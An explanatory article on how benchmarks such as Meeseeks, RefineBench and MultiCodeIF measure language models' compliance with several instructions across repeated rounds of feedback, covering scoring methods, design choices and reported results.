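# How language models follow several instructions over repeated rounds of correction

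## What does it mean to follow several instructions over rounds of correction?

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write a response that meets the user's conditions, such as a word limit or a formal tone. Users often set several conditions at once. The model often misses some, the user points out which, and the model tries again. Several research groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure) to measure how much such correction helps, and their results are hard to reconcile. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models come close to perfect within five rounds of feedback, but *Meeseeks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all models still fell short after 20 rounds.

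A language model keeps no memory of its own between responses. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model writes its next response from that text. A correction therefore adds a few lines to the text but doesn't change the model, which has to work from the original request, the failed answer and the correction all at once.

A requirement is one checkable condition on the response. A verifier checks whether the response meets it. The verifier can be a short program for a requirement like word count, or a second language model acting as judge for one like tone. A round is one cycle of response and check, and round 1 begins with the first response.

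### A request for 72 comments

Meeseeks comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and its code repository, Meituan LongCat's *Meeseeks Benchmark*, introduces the method with a small example. The prompt asks for 32 colloquial and 40 formal comments of the kind viewers leave under short videos. Each must be exactly 7 characters long, and none may contain the words "this", "good" or "that". The benchmark breaks the request into five requirements:

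- the response contains 32 colloquial comments
- it contains 40 formal comments
- every comment has exactly 7 characters
- no comment repeats another
- no comment contains a forbidden word

The prompt never mentions repeats. That requirement is implicit, though few users would be happy with the same comment 40 times.

Suppose the round 1 answer meets every requirement except length, because one of its 72 comments, "mom prouds of you", is too short. The user's next prompt is a feedback message containing the failed requirement, the comment, its word count (4 instead of 7), and an instruction to return only a corrected response. It leaves out the four requirements that passed. In round 2, the model must rewrite the whole list with that comment fixed, perhaps as "Your mom must be so proud today" (an invented example, since the repository gives no second answer). The task ends if the new list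 passes all five checks, but the model may drop or repeat a comment while rewriting all 72.

The prompt in this example asks for characters, but the program counts words. "mom prouds of you" has four words and 17 characters, counting spaces, and the repository files the check under generating an accurate number of words. The mismatch is probably a slip in translation from Chinese, where writers measure length in characters. A model that took the prompt literally and wrote "love it" would fail, and only the feedback would give it a chance to work out why. Every score in this field comes from a verifier, which may check for something other than what the user asked for.

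### Two pass rates

The imagined round 1 answer meets four requirements out of five. It scores 80% on the requirement-level pass rate, which is the share of all individual requirements that the responses meet, and zero on the task-level pass rate, which is the share of responses that meet every requirement. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Meeseeks paper, calls the task-level rate the utility rate, because a response is considered usable only if all of it is right. That is a little harsh on a list with one bad comment, which the user could fix by hand, but it is fair for output that goes straight into another program.

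The gap between the two rates grows with the number of requirements. If a model meets each of $k$ requirements with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, it meets all of them with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.95$, that is 77% for five requirements and 60% for ten. To get 95% of ten-requirement tasks fully right, the model needs to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies within a single requirement. The length rule covers 72 comments, and a model that gets each comment's length right 99% of the time gets all 72 right less than half the time.

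Real requirements are not independent, so multiplying their individual success rates can overestimate or underestimate how often a response meets all of them. If a model meets each of ten requirements in 95% of responses, it meets all ten in 95% of responses when the misses all fall in the same responses, and in 50% when no two misses share a response.

*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names the possible relations between two requirements, A and B. A enhances B if responses that satisfy A satisfy B better than responses do on average, interferes with B if they satisfy it worse, and is neutral if the difference is negligible. The paper treats these influences as directed, so A might help B without B helping A. With plain pass/fail checks, if A helps B then B must also help A, and the same holds for interference, so the direction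 can matter only where scores allow partial credit. The comments offer a plausible case of interference. On the literal reading, there are few different things to write in 7 characters, so a model that keeps to the length will find it harder to avoid repeats.

The strength of these relations seems to depend on the kind of requirement. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports both positive and negative correlations, some of them large. For the model DeepSeek-R1, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language correlate at 0.87, which is not very surprising because the two criteria overlap a good deal in meaning. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used 36 types of requirement that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. She found that missing one requirement was close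 to independent of missing another, with an average correlation of 0.067 across 601 pairs. Most of the dependence she found came from shared features of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that involves the sentence count.

Even so, multiplying the pass rates for single requirements predicts a particular model's results poorly. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks with one to three program-checked requirements. Most models kept about a third of their single-requirement pass rate when the number rose to three, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. If the requirements were independent, a model at 41% would keep about 17% of its rate, and a model at 16% would keep about 3%. Failures therefore occur together more often than independence predicts. The requirements may affect each other, or some tasks may be harder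 than others, but these figures can't separate the two explanations.

Because misses bunch together, the two pass rates can also rank models in opposite orders. In Vasileva's tests, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual requirements and got 12.4% of tasks fully right. Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer requirements, 42.1%, but got 39.4% of tasks fully right. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's misses bunch together. When a paper reports only one of the rates, readers can't infer the other from it.

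### From one answer to many turns

Checking requirements by program goes back largely to IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Human grading was slow and expensive, and grading by a language model was only as reliable as the model. They therefore wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. A program that checks for an exact closing line will miss it if the model sets the line in bold, so they also computed a looser score after stripping such formatting, though this wrongly accepts some responses. On the strict score, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions in November 2023, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.8%.

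IFEval scores have since risen close to the maximum. Meituan's model card for *LongCat Flash Chat* lists seven models from 2025, all scoring between 83.9% and 89.7%, and by late 2026 Xu and colleagues described frontier models as near perfect on the benchmark. IFEval no longer distinguishes strong models from one another because they all score so high. Benchmark builders responded with more requirements per task, harder requirements, and conversations instead of single prompts.

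The table gives both pass rates for four of these benchmarks. Their requirements differ in difficulty, so only the gap between the two rates in each row means much.

| Source | Requirements per task | Models | Requirement-level | Task-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | mostly 1 to 3 | GPT-4 (2023) | 83.6% | 76.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, program-checked tasks | 1 to 3 | average of 14 models (2026) | 37.5% | 25.1% |
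| Lee and colleagues, round 1 | 9.9 on average | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 72.5% | 29.5% |
| Vasileva | 8 | average of 15 models (2026) | 40.7% | 5.7% |

### Three settings called "multi-turn"

The move to conversations brought a confusion of terms, because researchers use "multi-turn" for at least three different situations.

In guided refinement, the model revises its answer after feedback that names what is wrong. The Meeseeks example works this way, as does one half of RefineBench, where a judge model goes through a checklist of yes/no questions about the response. The software turns each failed question into an instruction, so "Does the response accurately...?" becomes "The response should accurately...". This feedback identifies the requirement the model missed, but it is less detailed than the feedback in the Meeseeks example, which included the quoted comment and the count of 4.

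In self-refinement, the model revises without any such information. The RefineBench prompt for this setting lets the model either keep improving its previous response or declare that nothing is left to refine. With the video comments, the model would have to notice by itself that one of the 72 lines is too short.

Requirements can also accumulate, with new ones arriving at later turns while the old ones stay in force, even if the model has made no mistake. For example, a user asks for the comments and two messages later adds that none of them should mention the price. In the tasks of Xu and colleagues, the earlier replies are fixed text from when they built the benchmark. The model under test writes only the final response, which has to satisfy everything the user has asked for. It gets no feedback on that response and no chance to revise it. Wang and colleagues say they built Meeseeks because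 existing benchmarks either stopped after one turn or kept adding requirements without letting the model correct itself.

Confusing these settings leads to badly wrong conclusions. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with both kinds of refinement on the same problems, starting from 29.5% of tasks fully right. After five rounds, the model got 31.3% fully right with self-refinement and 94.7% with guided refinement. It did poorly at self-refinement mostly because it didn't know what to revise, but someone who saw only that result would conclude that it couldn't revise its work. Guided refinement is the main subject here, and self-refinement and accumulating requirements are included for comparison.

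People ask for revisions fairly often, which makes all of this matter more. Lee and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 10.24% of 159,134 queries asked for some form of refinement. This figure is rough, because they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify the queries and included only English conversations. The prompt they print for it also has just two labels, one for refinement requests that say what to change and one for those that don't. It has no label for queries that don't ask for refinement, so it is unclear how they set aside the other 90%. But even if the true share were half of what they report, about one query in twenty would be a request for refinement.

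## How does a benchmark run a correction loop and score it?

In a real conversation, the user reads each answer, spots what is wrong and writes the correction. A benchmark has to do this in software. Meeseeks has over 700 tasks and allows up to 20 rounds, so testing one model can take around 14,000 responses (fewer if tasks end early), each needing several checks. The measured improvement across rounds depends partly on the model and partly on how the software checks responses and what feedback it sends back.

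### One round of Meeseeks

The setup instructions from Meituan LongCat call for three language models. The tested model writes the responses, an extract model finds the parts of each response that need checking, and a score model judges those parts, while ordinary programs do the counting.

In the example of the request for 72 short-video comments, the tested model's first response will probably contain more than the comments themselves. It may open with a greeting, put the colloquial and formal comments under separate headings, and number them. Extraction turns the response into plain lists containing what each requirement's check needs. The check for 32 colloquial comments needs only the colloquial list, while the length check needs every comment.

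The software then checks each requirement separately and records a pass or a fail. A program can easily check length, repeats and forbidden words. The requirement for 32 colloquial comments is less clear, because it combines a count with a judgement about style. Its capability tag, a label for the skill that a requirement tests, is "Element number requirement", which suggests the check is mostly about the count. If so, 32 formal sentences under a "colloquial" heading might well pass.

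If a response fails any check, the software fills in a feedback template, so every model gets its corrections in the same wording. The message about length gives the allowed values as a range, [7, 7], which lets the same template work for a rule like "50 to 100 words". The closing instruction to return only the answer makes extraction easier by discouraging greetings and apologies. The tested model then writes a complete new response, and the software repeats the extraction and all the checks.

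### Extraction by generated code

Using a language model to extract the comments from a response can introduce errors, because the model copies by generating the text again, word by word. It might correct "mom prouds of you" to "mom is proud of you", which changes the count from four words to five. It might skip one of 72 comments. It might also drop the second copy of a repeated comment, and then the check for repeats would pass a list that should fail.

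In Meeseeks, the extract model instead writes a short function that cuts the text out. For a numbered list, the function could look like this (an invented example):

```python
import re

def extract(response):
    return re.findall(r"^\d+\.\s*(.+)$", response, flags=re.M)
```

The function returns whatever follows the number on each numbered line, exactly as the tested model wrote it, typos included. A response with bullet points or a table would need a different function, so a model has to write it. The function can still fail. If it searches for "1." and the response has "1)", it returns an empty list, which is much easier to notice than one corrected typo among 72 comments.

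Extraction errors matter more in a correction loop than in a single-turn test because they also produce wrong feedback. In the corrected-typo example, the feedback would quote a comment that the tested model never wrote.

Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the extract and score models. Meituan LongCat recommends Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code, for extraction and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for scoring. The names in the settings file are reversed, with the "QWEN_CODER" settings used for the score model, so anyone who goes by the names will swap the two models. The instructions also allow Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4, and even permit one model to fill all three roles, so that the tested model scores its own answers. Two laboratories can therefore get different Meeseeks scores for the same model, and a published score is hard to interpret without the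 names of the extract and score models.

### From verdicts to scores

Each round ends with a table of passes and fails. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ meets its requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. There are $N$ responses, and response $i$ has $m_i$ requirements. The utility rate is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

The product equals 1 only if every requirement passes, so a single miss reduces a response's contribution to zero.

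The Meeseeks Score gives partial credit. In the simplest kind of partial credit, every requirement within a response counts equally, and the average over responses is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

Suppose a user asks for a product description with exactly three sentences, at most 25 words, a price, and no use of the word "best". The model writes: "Our kettle boils a litre in two minutes. It costs £30. It is the best kettle for small kitchens." The response has three sentences, 19 words and a price, but it uses "best", so it contributes 0 to $U$ and 3/4 to $S$.

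If a second response passes a task with only one requirement, $U$ over the two responses is 50% and $S$ is 87.5%. The requirement-level pass rate is 80%, because four of the five requirements passed across both responses. The two partial-credit scores differ because $S$ gives each response equal weight, while the requirement-level pass rate gives each requirement equal weight.

Benchmarks can also use capability tags to score a response. In the Meeseeks example with 72 comments, the length rule has two tags, one for short texts of up to ten words and one for hitting an exact number. The two rules about how many comments to write share a single tag. If only the length rule fails, the response meets 80% of its requirements. Four of the six tag labels belong to requirements that passed, so counting labels gives 67%. Averaging over the five distinct skills gives 60%. All three scores are reasonable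 summaries, but they span 20 points, which is more than many of the differences between models that benchmark papers discuss.

The utility rate and partial credit also move at different times. If a response fails three of ten requirements and the model fixes one per round, partial credit rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 100%. The utility rate for that response stays at 0 until the last requirement is fixed, then jumps to 1. A flat utility rate can therefore hide steady progress for a few rounds.

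### Which Meeseeks?

Meeseeks has several versions, and their scores are not comparable. The 2025 version has Chinese tasks, 38 capability tags and three rounds. Three rounds allow only two corrections, too few to tell a plateau from slow progress. The version that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 has 32 tags, over 700 tasks in Chinese and English, and up to 20 rounds. The number of tags or rounds is the quickest way to identify a score's version.

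Another version, *Meeseeks-Multilingual* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), separates general requirements, such as word counts, from regional ones, such as rules about Japanese kana (characters that stand for sounds). Trained annotators produced all of its data without help from language models. The software in the repository now runs in 11 languages and installs separate text-processing libraries for several of them. Counting words, for example, works differently in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

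### RefineBench and its checklists

For RefineBench, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 exam problems in 11 domains, including essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam, mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford, and items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%. They replaced charts with written descriptions.

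Each problem has a checklist of yes/no questions, 9.9 on average and at most 23. In one essay task, the model gets seven passages and must explain a rise in hate crimes using ideas from four of them, then discuss solutions from the viewpoint of two others. Two of the checklist questions are whether the response identified the core phenomenon in the first passage and whether it captured the human attributes that the next four describe. A program can't check questions like these, so GPT-4.1 judges the response by answering each one.

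Some of the institutions supplied their own marking criteria, but most problems had only a reference answer. For these, Lee and colleagues gave the problem and its reference answer to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had them draft a checklist, and revised the drafts by hand. They then used GPT-4.1 to grade the reference answers against the checklists and removed every item that a reference answer failed, which was 1.1% of the items. This filter mainly guards against items that contradict the reference answer, and it can't catch an item that requires something the reference answer contains but a good answer could leave out. Six experts with PhDs also reviewed 854 items from 100 problems and found 96.1% of them appropriate.

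The loop runs for five rounds. In each, the tested model writes an answer, GPT-4.1 goes through the checklist, and the software prepares the next query. As Lee and colleagues write the procedure, the model works from that query and its most recent answer. What the query contains depends on the setting:

- With full feedback, it lists every checklist item that the last answer failed.
- With partial feedback, it draws on only a fixed share of the checklist, and the model has to work out the rest for itself.
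- With no feedback, the model decides in each round whether to revise again or stop.

With partial feedback, the software may reveal $N'$ of the $N$ items on the checklist, where $N' = \lfloor N \times \text{ratio} \rfloor$ and the brackets mean rounding down. If the ratio is one half and the checklist has nine items, the software may reveal four and withholds the other five. The judge still scores the answer on all nine.

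RefineBench's main strength as an experiment is that it controls the feedback. It varies the amount of information while keeping the problems, the judge and the tested model the same, so apart from chance variation, any difference in results must come from the information. Meeseeks always sends full feedback, so its results can't separate knowing what to fix from being able to fix it.

### MultiCodeIF's repair loop

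When a computer rejects faulty code with an error message, the programmer revises it and tries again. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) applies this correction loop to requirements on how code is written. Its benchmark, MultiCodeIF, has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages, with requirements such as returning a list, using a particular library, or naming variables in a certain style.

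The requirements fall into 27 types. Programs check 16 of them, and language models check the other 11. The programs use tools like Tree-sitter, which breaks code into its grammatical parts and can detect features such as a particular data structure. The language models judge readability and some properties with a definite right answer, such as whether an algorithm's running time stays constant as its input grows. No simple program can determine that for arbitrary code.

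The benchmark's developers gave GPT-4-Turbo a piece of real code, a list of the programming concepts in it and a requirement from a prepared pool, and had it write a task to fit. They removed near-duplicates automatically and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,526 tasks with one requirement each. They made another 495 by having the model rewrite an existing task with one more requirement, then rewrite the result in the same way, so that each level of tasks has one more requirement than the level before.

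A level-2 task states both requirements at once in a new prompt. The model doesn't solve the level-1 version first, so the levels don't test how it handles requirements added over time. Correction rounds begin only when a response breaks a requirement. The model then gets structured feedback and tries to repair its code. In the paper's illustration, a model first gets both the algorithm and the variable names wrong. After feedback, it fixes some of the names but not the algorithm.

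MultiCodeIF scores this loop with IFRepair@k, which tracks compliance after $k$ rounds of repair. Each attempt builds on the last one and the feedback it received, whereas the similarly named pass@k, a common measure for code generation, gives a model $k$ independent attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any of them works. A model that makes the same mistake every time can do badly on both measures, but only the repair loop shows whether it responds to correction.

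The paper describes its repair results as average constraint satisfaction, so they aren't directly comparable with scores that count a task only when every requirement is met. The difference affects only the quarter of tasks that have more than one requirement. The paper also describes four refinement rounds. If the count starts after the first answer, the last of them is round 5 in the numbering used here, which is also where RefineBench stops.

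### Choices that shape the curve

The table compares the designs on the points most likely to affect how compliance changes over rounds.

| | Meeseeks (2026) | RefineBench (full feedback) | MultiCodeIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where requirements first appear | in the prompt, except implicit ones | partly in the prompt, in full only in the feedback | in the prompt |
| What happens to a response that passes | the task ends | no early exit in the written procedure | repair is for violations, so the task presumably ends |
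| Rounds | up to 20 | 5 | 4 of refinement |
| Feedback | failed requirement, with details such as the faulty text and its count | failed checklist item as an instruction | structured feedback on violations |
| Verifier | programs and a score model | GPT-4.1 | programs for 16 types, a language model for 11 |

More rounds can help a model only if it still has errors to fix and is able to fix them. They also make the test more expensive, and Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for a stopping point. In *Meeseeks-Multilingual*, the overall ranking of models settles by round 5, though rankings on regional requirements take longer. Five rounds are therefore enough to find out which model is better overall, but not necessarily where each model levels off, because all the models could keep improving without changing rank.

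Whether the model has to revise passing responses also affects the score, though less obviously. Suppose 60 of 100 responses pass in some round. The next correction repairs 20 of the 40 failures, but revising the 60 passing responses would break three of them. The task-level pass rate is then 80% if the benchmark leaves passing responses alone and 77% if it has the model revise everything. Leaving passing responses alone also means the task-level rate can never fall from one round to the next, because each task keeps its pass. The requirement-level rate can still fall, because a response that hasn't passed yet may lose requirements it had met.

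Meeseeks starts another round only if the last response failed at least one requirement. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues describe the cycle as repeating until the fifth round. They give no rule for ending early, even though the next query has no failures to list once an answer meets the whole checklist. If the cycle always runs to the fifth round, a high final score is harder to reach, because a model that has met the checklist must keep meeting it in later rounds.

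Meeseeks feedback can point to the faulty comment itself. RefineBench feedback identifies only the unmet criterion, such as capturing the human attributes in four passages, so the model has to find the weak place in its own essay. But specific feedback isn't always more useful. Hearing that a comment had four words does little for someone who can't write a natural seven-word one, while an essay writer who hears that a topic is missing already knows most of what to do.

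These three choices can't explain why strong models come close to perfect on RefineBench but not on Meeseeks, because all three should make Meeseeks easier to finish. Meeseeks allows four times as many rounds as RefineBench, ends a task once the response passes, and gives more detailed feedback.

The remaining choice, where the requirements first appear, would affect scores in the direction observed. In Meeseeks, the model has most of its requirements from the start. If it misses the word count in round 1, the feedback repeats a rule it already had and reports how far off it was. In RefineBench, the model sees the exam question in round 1 but not the checklist. Some checklist items follow directly from the question, as in the hate crime essay, but others may depend on what the reference answer happened to cover. The round 1 score therefore partly measures how well the model guesses the checklist,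 and the feedback then reveals the items it missed. Because the models that drafted the checklists had the reference answers, an item for a mathematics problem could even contain a step of the solution.

Some of RefineBench's steep rise may therefore come from new information rather than skill at correcting mistakes. One could test this directly by putting the whole checklist in the original prompt and measuring how much of the rise already appears in round 1. This test wouldn't explain the whole difference between the benchmarks, because their tasks also differ. Covering the right points in an essay requires far less precision than writing 72 comments of exactly the right length.

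## How much do models improve, and where do they stop?

Feedback helped all 11 models tested on the 2025 version of Meeseeks. Their utility rates (the share of tasks a model gets fully right) rose by 13 to 30 percentage points between round 1 and round 3. The paper's text mentions gains of over 50 points, but its results table contains none that large. The larger figure may be a relative gain. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 31.2% to 53.1%, which is 22 points but a relative increase of 70%.

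### Three rounds of Meeseeks

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, got 58.3% of tasks fully right in round 1, 73.4% in round 2 and 78.1% in round 3. GPT-4o got 31.2%, 45.3% and 53.1%. The first correction added about 15 points for o3-mini and 14 for GPT-4o, and the second added about 5 and 8.

o3-mini is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and GPT-4o is not. Reasoning models tend to lead in round 1 of Meeseeks, and their lead narrows as the rounds go on. For this pair it narrows only slightly, from 27 points to 25. A narrowing lead also doesn't have to mean that reasoning models make worse use of feedback, because a model that fails fewer tasks has less left to gain. The repair rate, which is the probability that a failing response passes after the next round, allows for this. In round 2, o3-mini repaired 36% of its failures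 and GPT-4o repaired 20%. In round 3, the rates were 18% and 14%. By this measure o3-mini stayed ahead throughout.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is built on the same base as the company's DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. R1 started ahead of V3 on Meeseeks but had fallen behind by round 3. The same arithmetic can't explain this, because having fewer failures to fix can shrink a lead but can't reverse it. V3 must have repaired a larger share of its failures than R1 did.

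Three rounds of Meeseeks show that gains shrink, but not where they stop. If each gain kept the same ratio to the one before it, o3-mini would level off at about 80% and GPT-4o at about 63%. However, the same method applied to GPT-4o's first three rounds on RefineBench predicts a ceiling of 60%, and the model reached 70.5% by round 5.

### Twenty rounds, and newer models

The 2026 version ran for enough rounds to check whether models stop improving. Wang and colleagues report that models differ vastly and that nearly all of them show "suboptimal performance" even after 20 rounds. "Suboptimal" could describe a model stuck at 60% or one at 97%. It also doesn't imply a plateau, since a model still gaining a point per round at round 20 would be suboptimal too.

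Meituan has published Meeseeks scores for somewhat newer models, as one row in a long table of benchmarks. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives these figures for the Chinese tasks:

| Model | Meeseeks (Chinese) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 43.0% | 89.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 MoE-2507 | 35.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.1% | 88.4% |
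| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.8% | 86.7% |

All seven models score far lower on Meeseeks than on IFEval, the older single-turn test, and they rank differently. GPT-4.1 is sixth on IFEval but third on Meeseeks. Meituan built both Meeseeks and the model that scores highest on it, though that model leads Kimi K2 by only 0.2 points.

These scores are little evidence of how well models respond to correction, because the row is labelled "acc", for accuracy, with no round number to show how much feedback the models had received. The low scores are also not evidence of a decline since o3-mini's 78.1%, because the version, the round and the scoring may all differ. Reasoning settings can affect scores too. For *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's evaluators switched off the thinking mode of Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that included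 Meeseeks. If they did the same for the table above, it understates what those models can do.

For 2026 models, the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives IFEval scores but no Meeseeks scores. The six models in its table score between 86.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 96.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) on IFEval, which has no rounds of correction.

### Four rounds of code repair

MultiCodeIF, the benchmark of requirements on how code is written, gives models more rounds of correction than the 2025 version of Meeseeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 63.0% of requirements on average before any feedback and 83.4% after four rounds of repair. GPT-4o improved from 62.1% to 78.6%. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

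Claude and GPT-4o were less than a point apart at the start and almost five points apart at the end. Feedback removed 55% of Claude's initial shortfall and 44% of GPT-4o's. A user who chose between them based on their first answers would have missed that Claude responds noticeably better to correction.

The gains are also large compared with the differences between models. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the six models, met 44.8% of requirements in round 1, about 18 points below Claude. Claude then gained 20 points over four rounds of feedback.

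Even so, about one requirement in six remained unmet after the last round. This average probably overstates how well models handle several requirements, because most tasks have just one. Before any repair, models got 54.5% of tasks with one requirement fully right, but only 18.8% of tasks with several.

### RefineBench with and without feedback

Lee and colleagues ran 34 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, through five rounds each of guided refinement and self-refinement. The table shows the share of tasks that each of eight models got fully right.

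| Model | Round 1 | Round 2, guided | Round 3, guided | Round 4, guided | Round 5, guided | Round 5, self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 94.3% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 74.8% | 92.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 20.9% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 19.3% |
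| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 16.0% | 44.8% | 60.7% | 71.8% | 77.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 44.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% | 70.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 30.1% | 1.0% |

Self-refinement barely changes any model's score. Over five rounds, the changes range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6, and 20 of the 34 models end slightly lower than they began. The gains from guided refinement must therefore come from the feedback rather than from the extra attempts.

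Models also revise little without feedback. On average they declare themselves finished around round 3 or 4, when most of their answers are still incomplete. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gets 69.7% shorter after round 1, and in one example the model mostly confirms that its earlier answer looks consistent. Longer reasoning raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores overall, but they still hardly rise from round to round. Law problems are an exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 also improves its answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition where it already solves many problems on the first attempt.

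Guided refinement, by contrast, brings 11 of the 34 models above 90% by round 5, and the median model to about 75%. Lee and colleagues' description of the results as "near-perfect" therefore fits only some of the models. They attribute near-perfect results to commercial models and to open models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Among the large open models, however, only DeepSeek-R1 passes 90%. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, ends at 64.9%.

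GPT-5 has the second-highest score in round 1 but ends at 79.0%, well below o3-mini, an older and smaller model. This may be because Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). If GPT-5 ran out of tokens on some problems, more feedback wouldn't help it finish them. The two Qwen3 models in the table fit this possible explanation, because the version that reasons at length ends 12 points below the one that answers directly. But o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did very well under the same limit, so the explanation needs to be checked against the length of GPT-5's responses.

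A reversal like DeepSeek's on Meeseeks happens here too. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason starts slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (6.5% against 4.7%) but finishes 10 points behind. Ten of the eleven models above 90% are reasoning models, so reasoning in general is not the problem. It seems that training a model to reason can improve its first answers without making it better at using corrections.

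Five rounds are also too few to show where many of these models plateau. Between rounds 4 and 5, GPT-4o gained 4.3 points, DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.0. OpenAI's o1 stopped improving, scoring 90.9% in both rounds.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to improve its answer because it doesn't know what is required, because it knows the requirement but doesn't see that its answer misses it, or because it sees the problem but can't fix it. An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps to separate these causes. After round 1, they gave two models the whole checklist but didn't tell them which items their answers had failed. The table compares this with the two standard settings.

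| Model | Information after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | the failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

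In round 2, the checklist alone is nearly as useful as a list of failures, and for Llama it is slightly more useful. Most of the first big improvement in guided refinement therefore comes from learning what the judge checks rather than from being told which items the model missed.

From round 2 on, both models improve much more with a fresh list of failed items each round than with the checklist. With the checklist, Gemini's failure rate falls from 29.3% of tasks in round 2 to 24.2% in round 5, a reduction of only about a sixth. With the lists of failed items, it falls from 23.6% to 5.3% over the same rounds, a reduction of more than three quarters. Llama's reductions are smaller, at 6% with the checklist and 47% with the lists.

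Both models fix many of the errors that remain after round 2 once the judge points them out, so their main difficulty is comparing their own answer with an explicit list of criteria and finding the gaps. Llama also has serious trouble fixing errors, since it still fails 30% of tasks after four rounds of precise feedback.

The comparison is imperfect because the whole checklist includes items the model has already met, while a list of failed items leaves them out. Seeing those items again may help the model keep meeting them when it rewrites, which might be why Llama did slightly better with the checklist in round 2.

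The experiment with partial feedback supports the same reading. When the software could reveal only half of the checklist, models fixed the revealed items accurately but still did poorly on the rest. Feedback on some omissions apparently didn't help them much in finding the others. If a person's correction mentions only two of four problems, the next answer will probably still have the other two.

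### Corrections from users

Real users often give vague, incomplete feedback, unlike the precise, complete feedback in benchmarks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how much ordinary user feedback adds to a single revision.

It is hard to know whether a real complaint is justified, so they first created errors. They took 500 difficult prompts with answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. The errors swapped cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a key name or flipped a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive user accounts from a database became an instruction to delete all user accounts. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote simulated user feedback at three levels of detail. The most detailed feedback explained how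 to fix the error, and the least detailed stated only that the answer was wrong.

Two models, the larger Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answers with and without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

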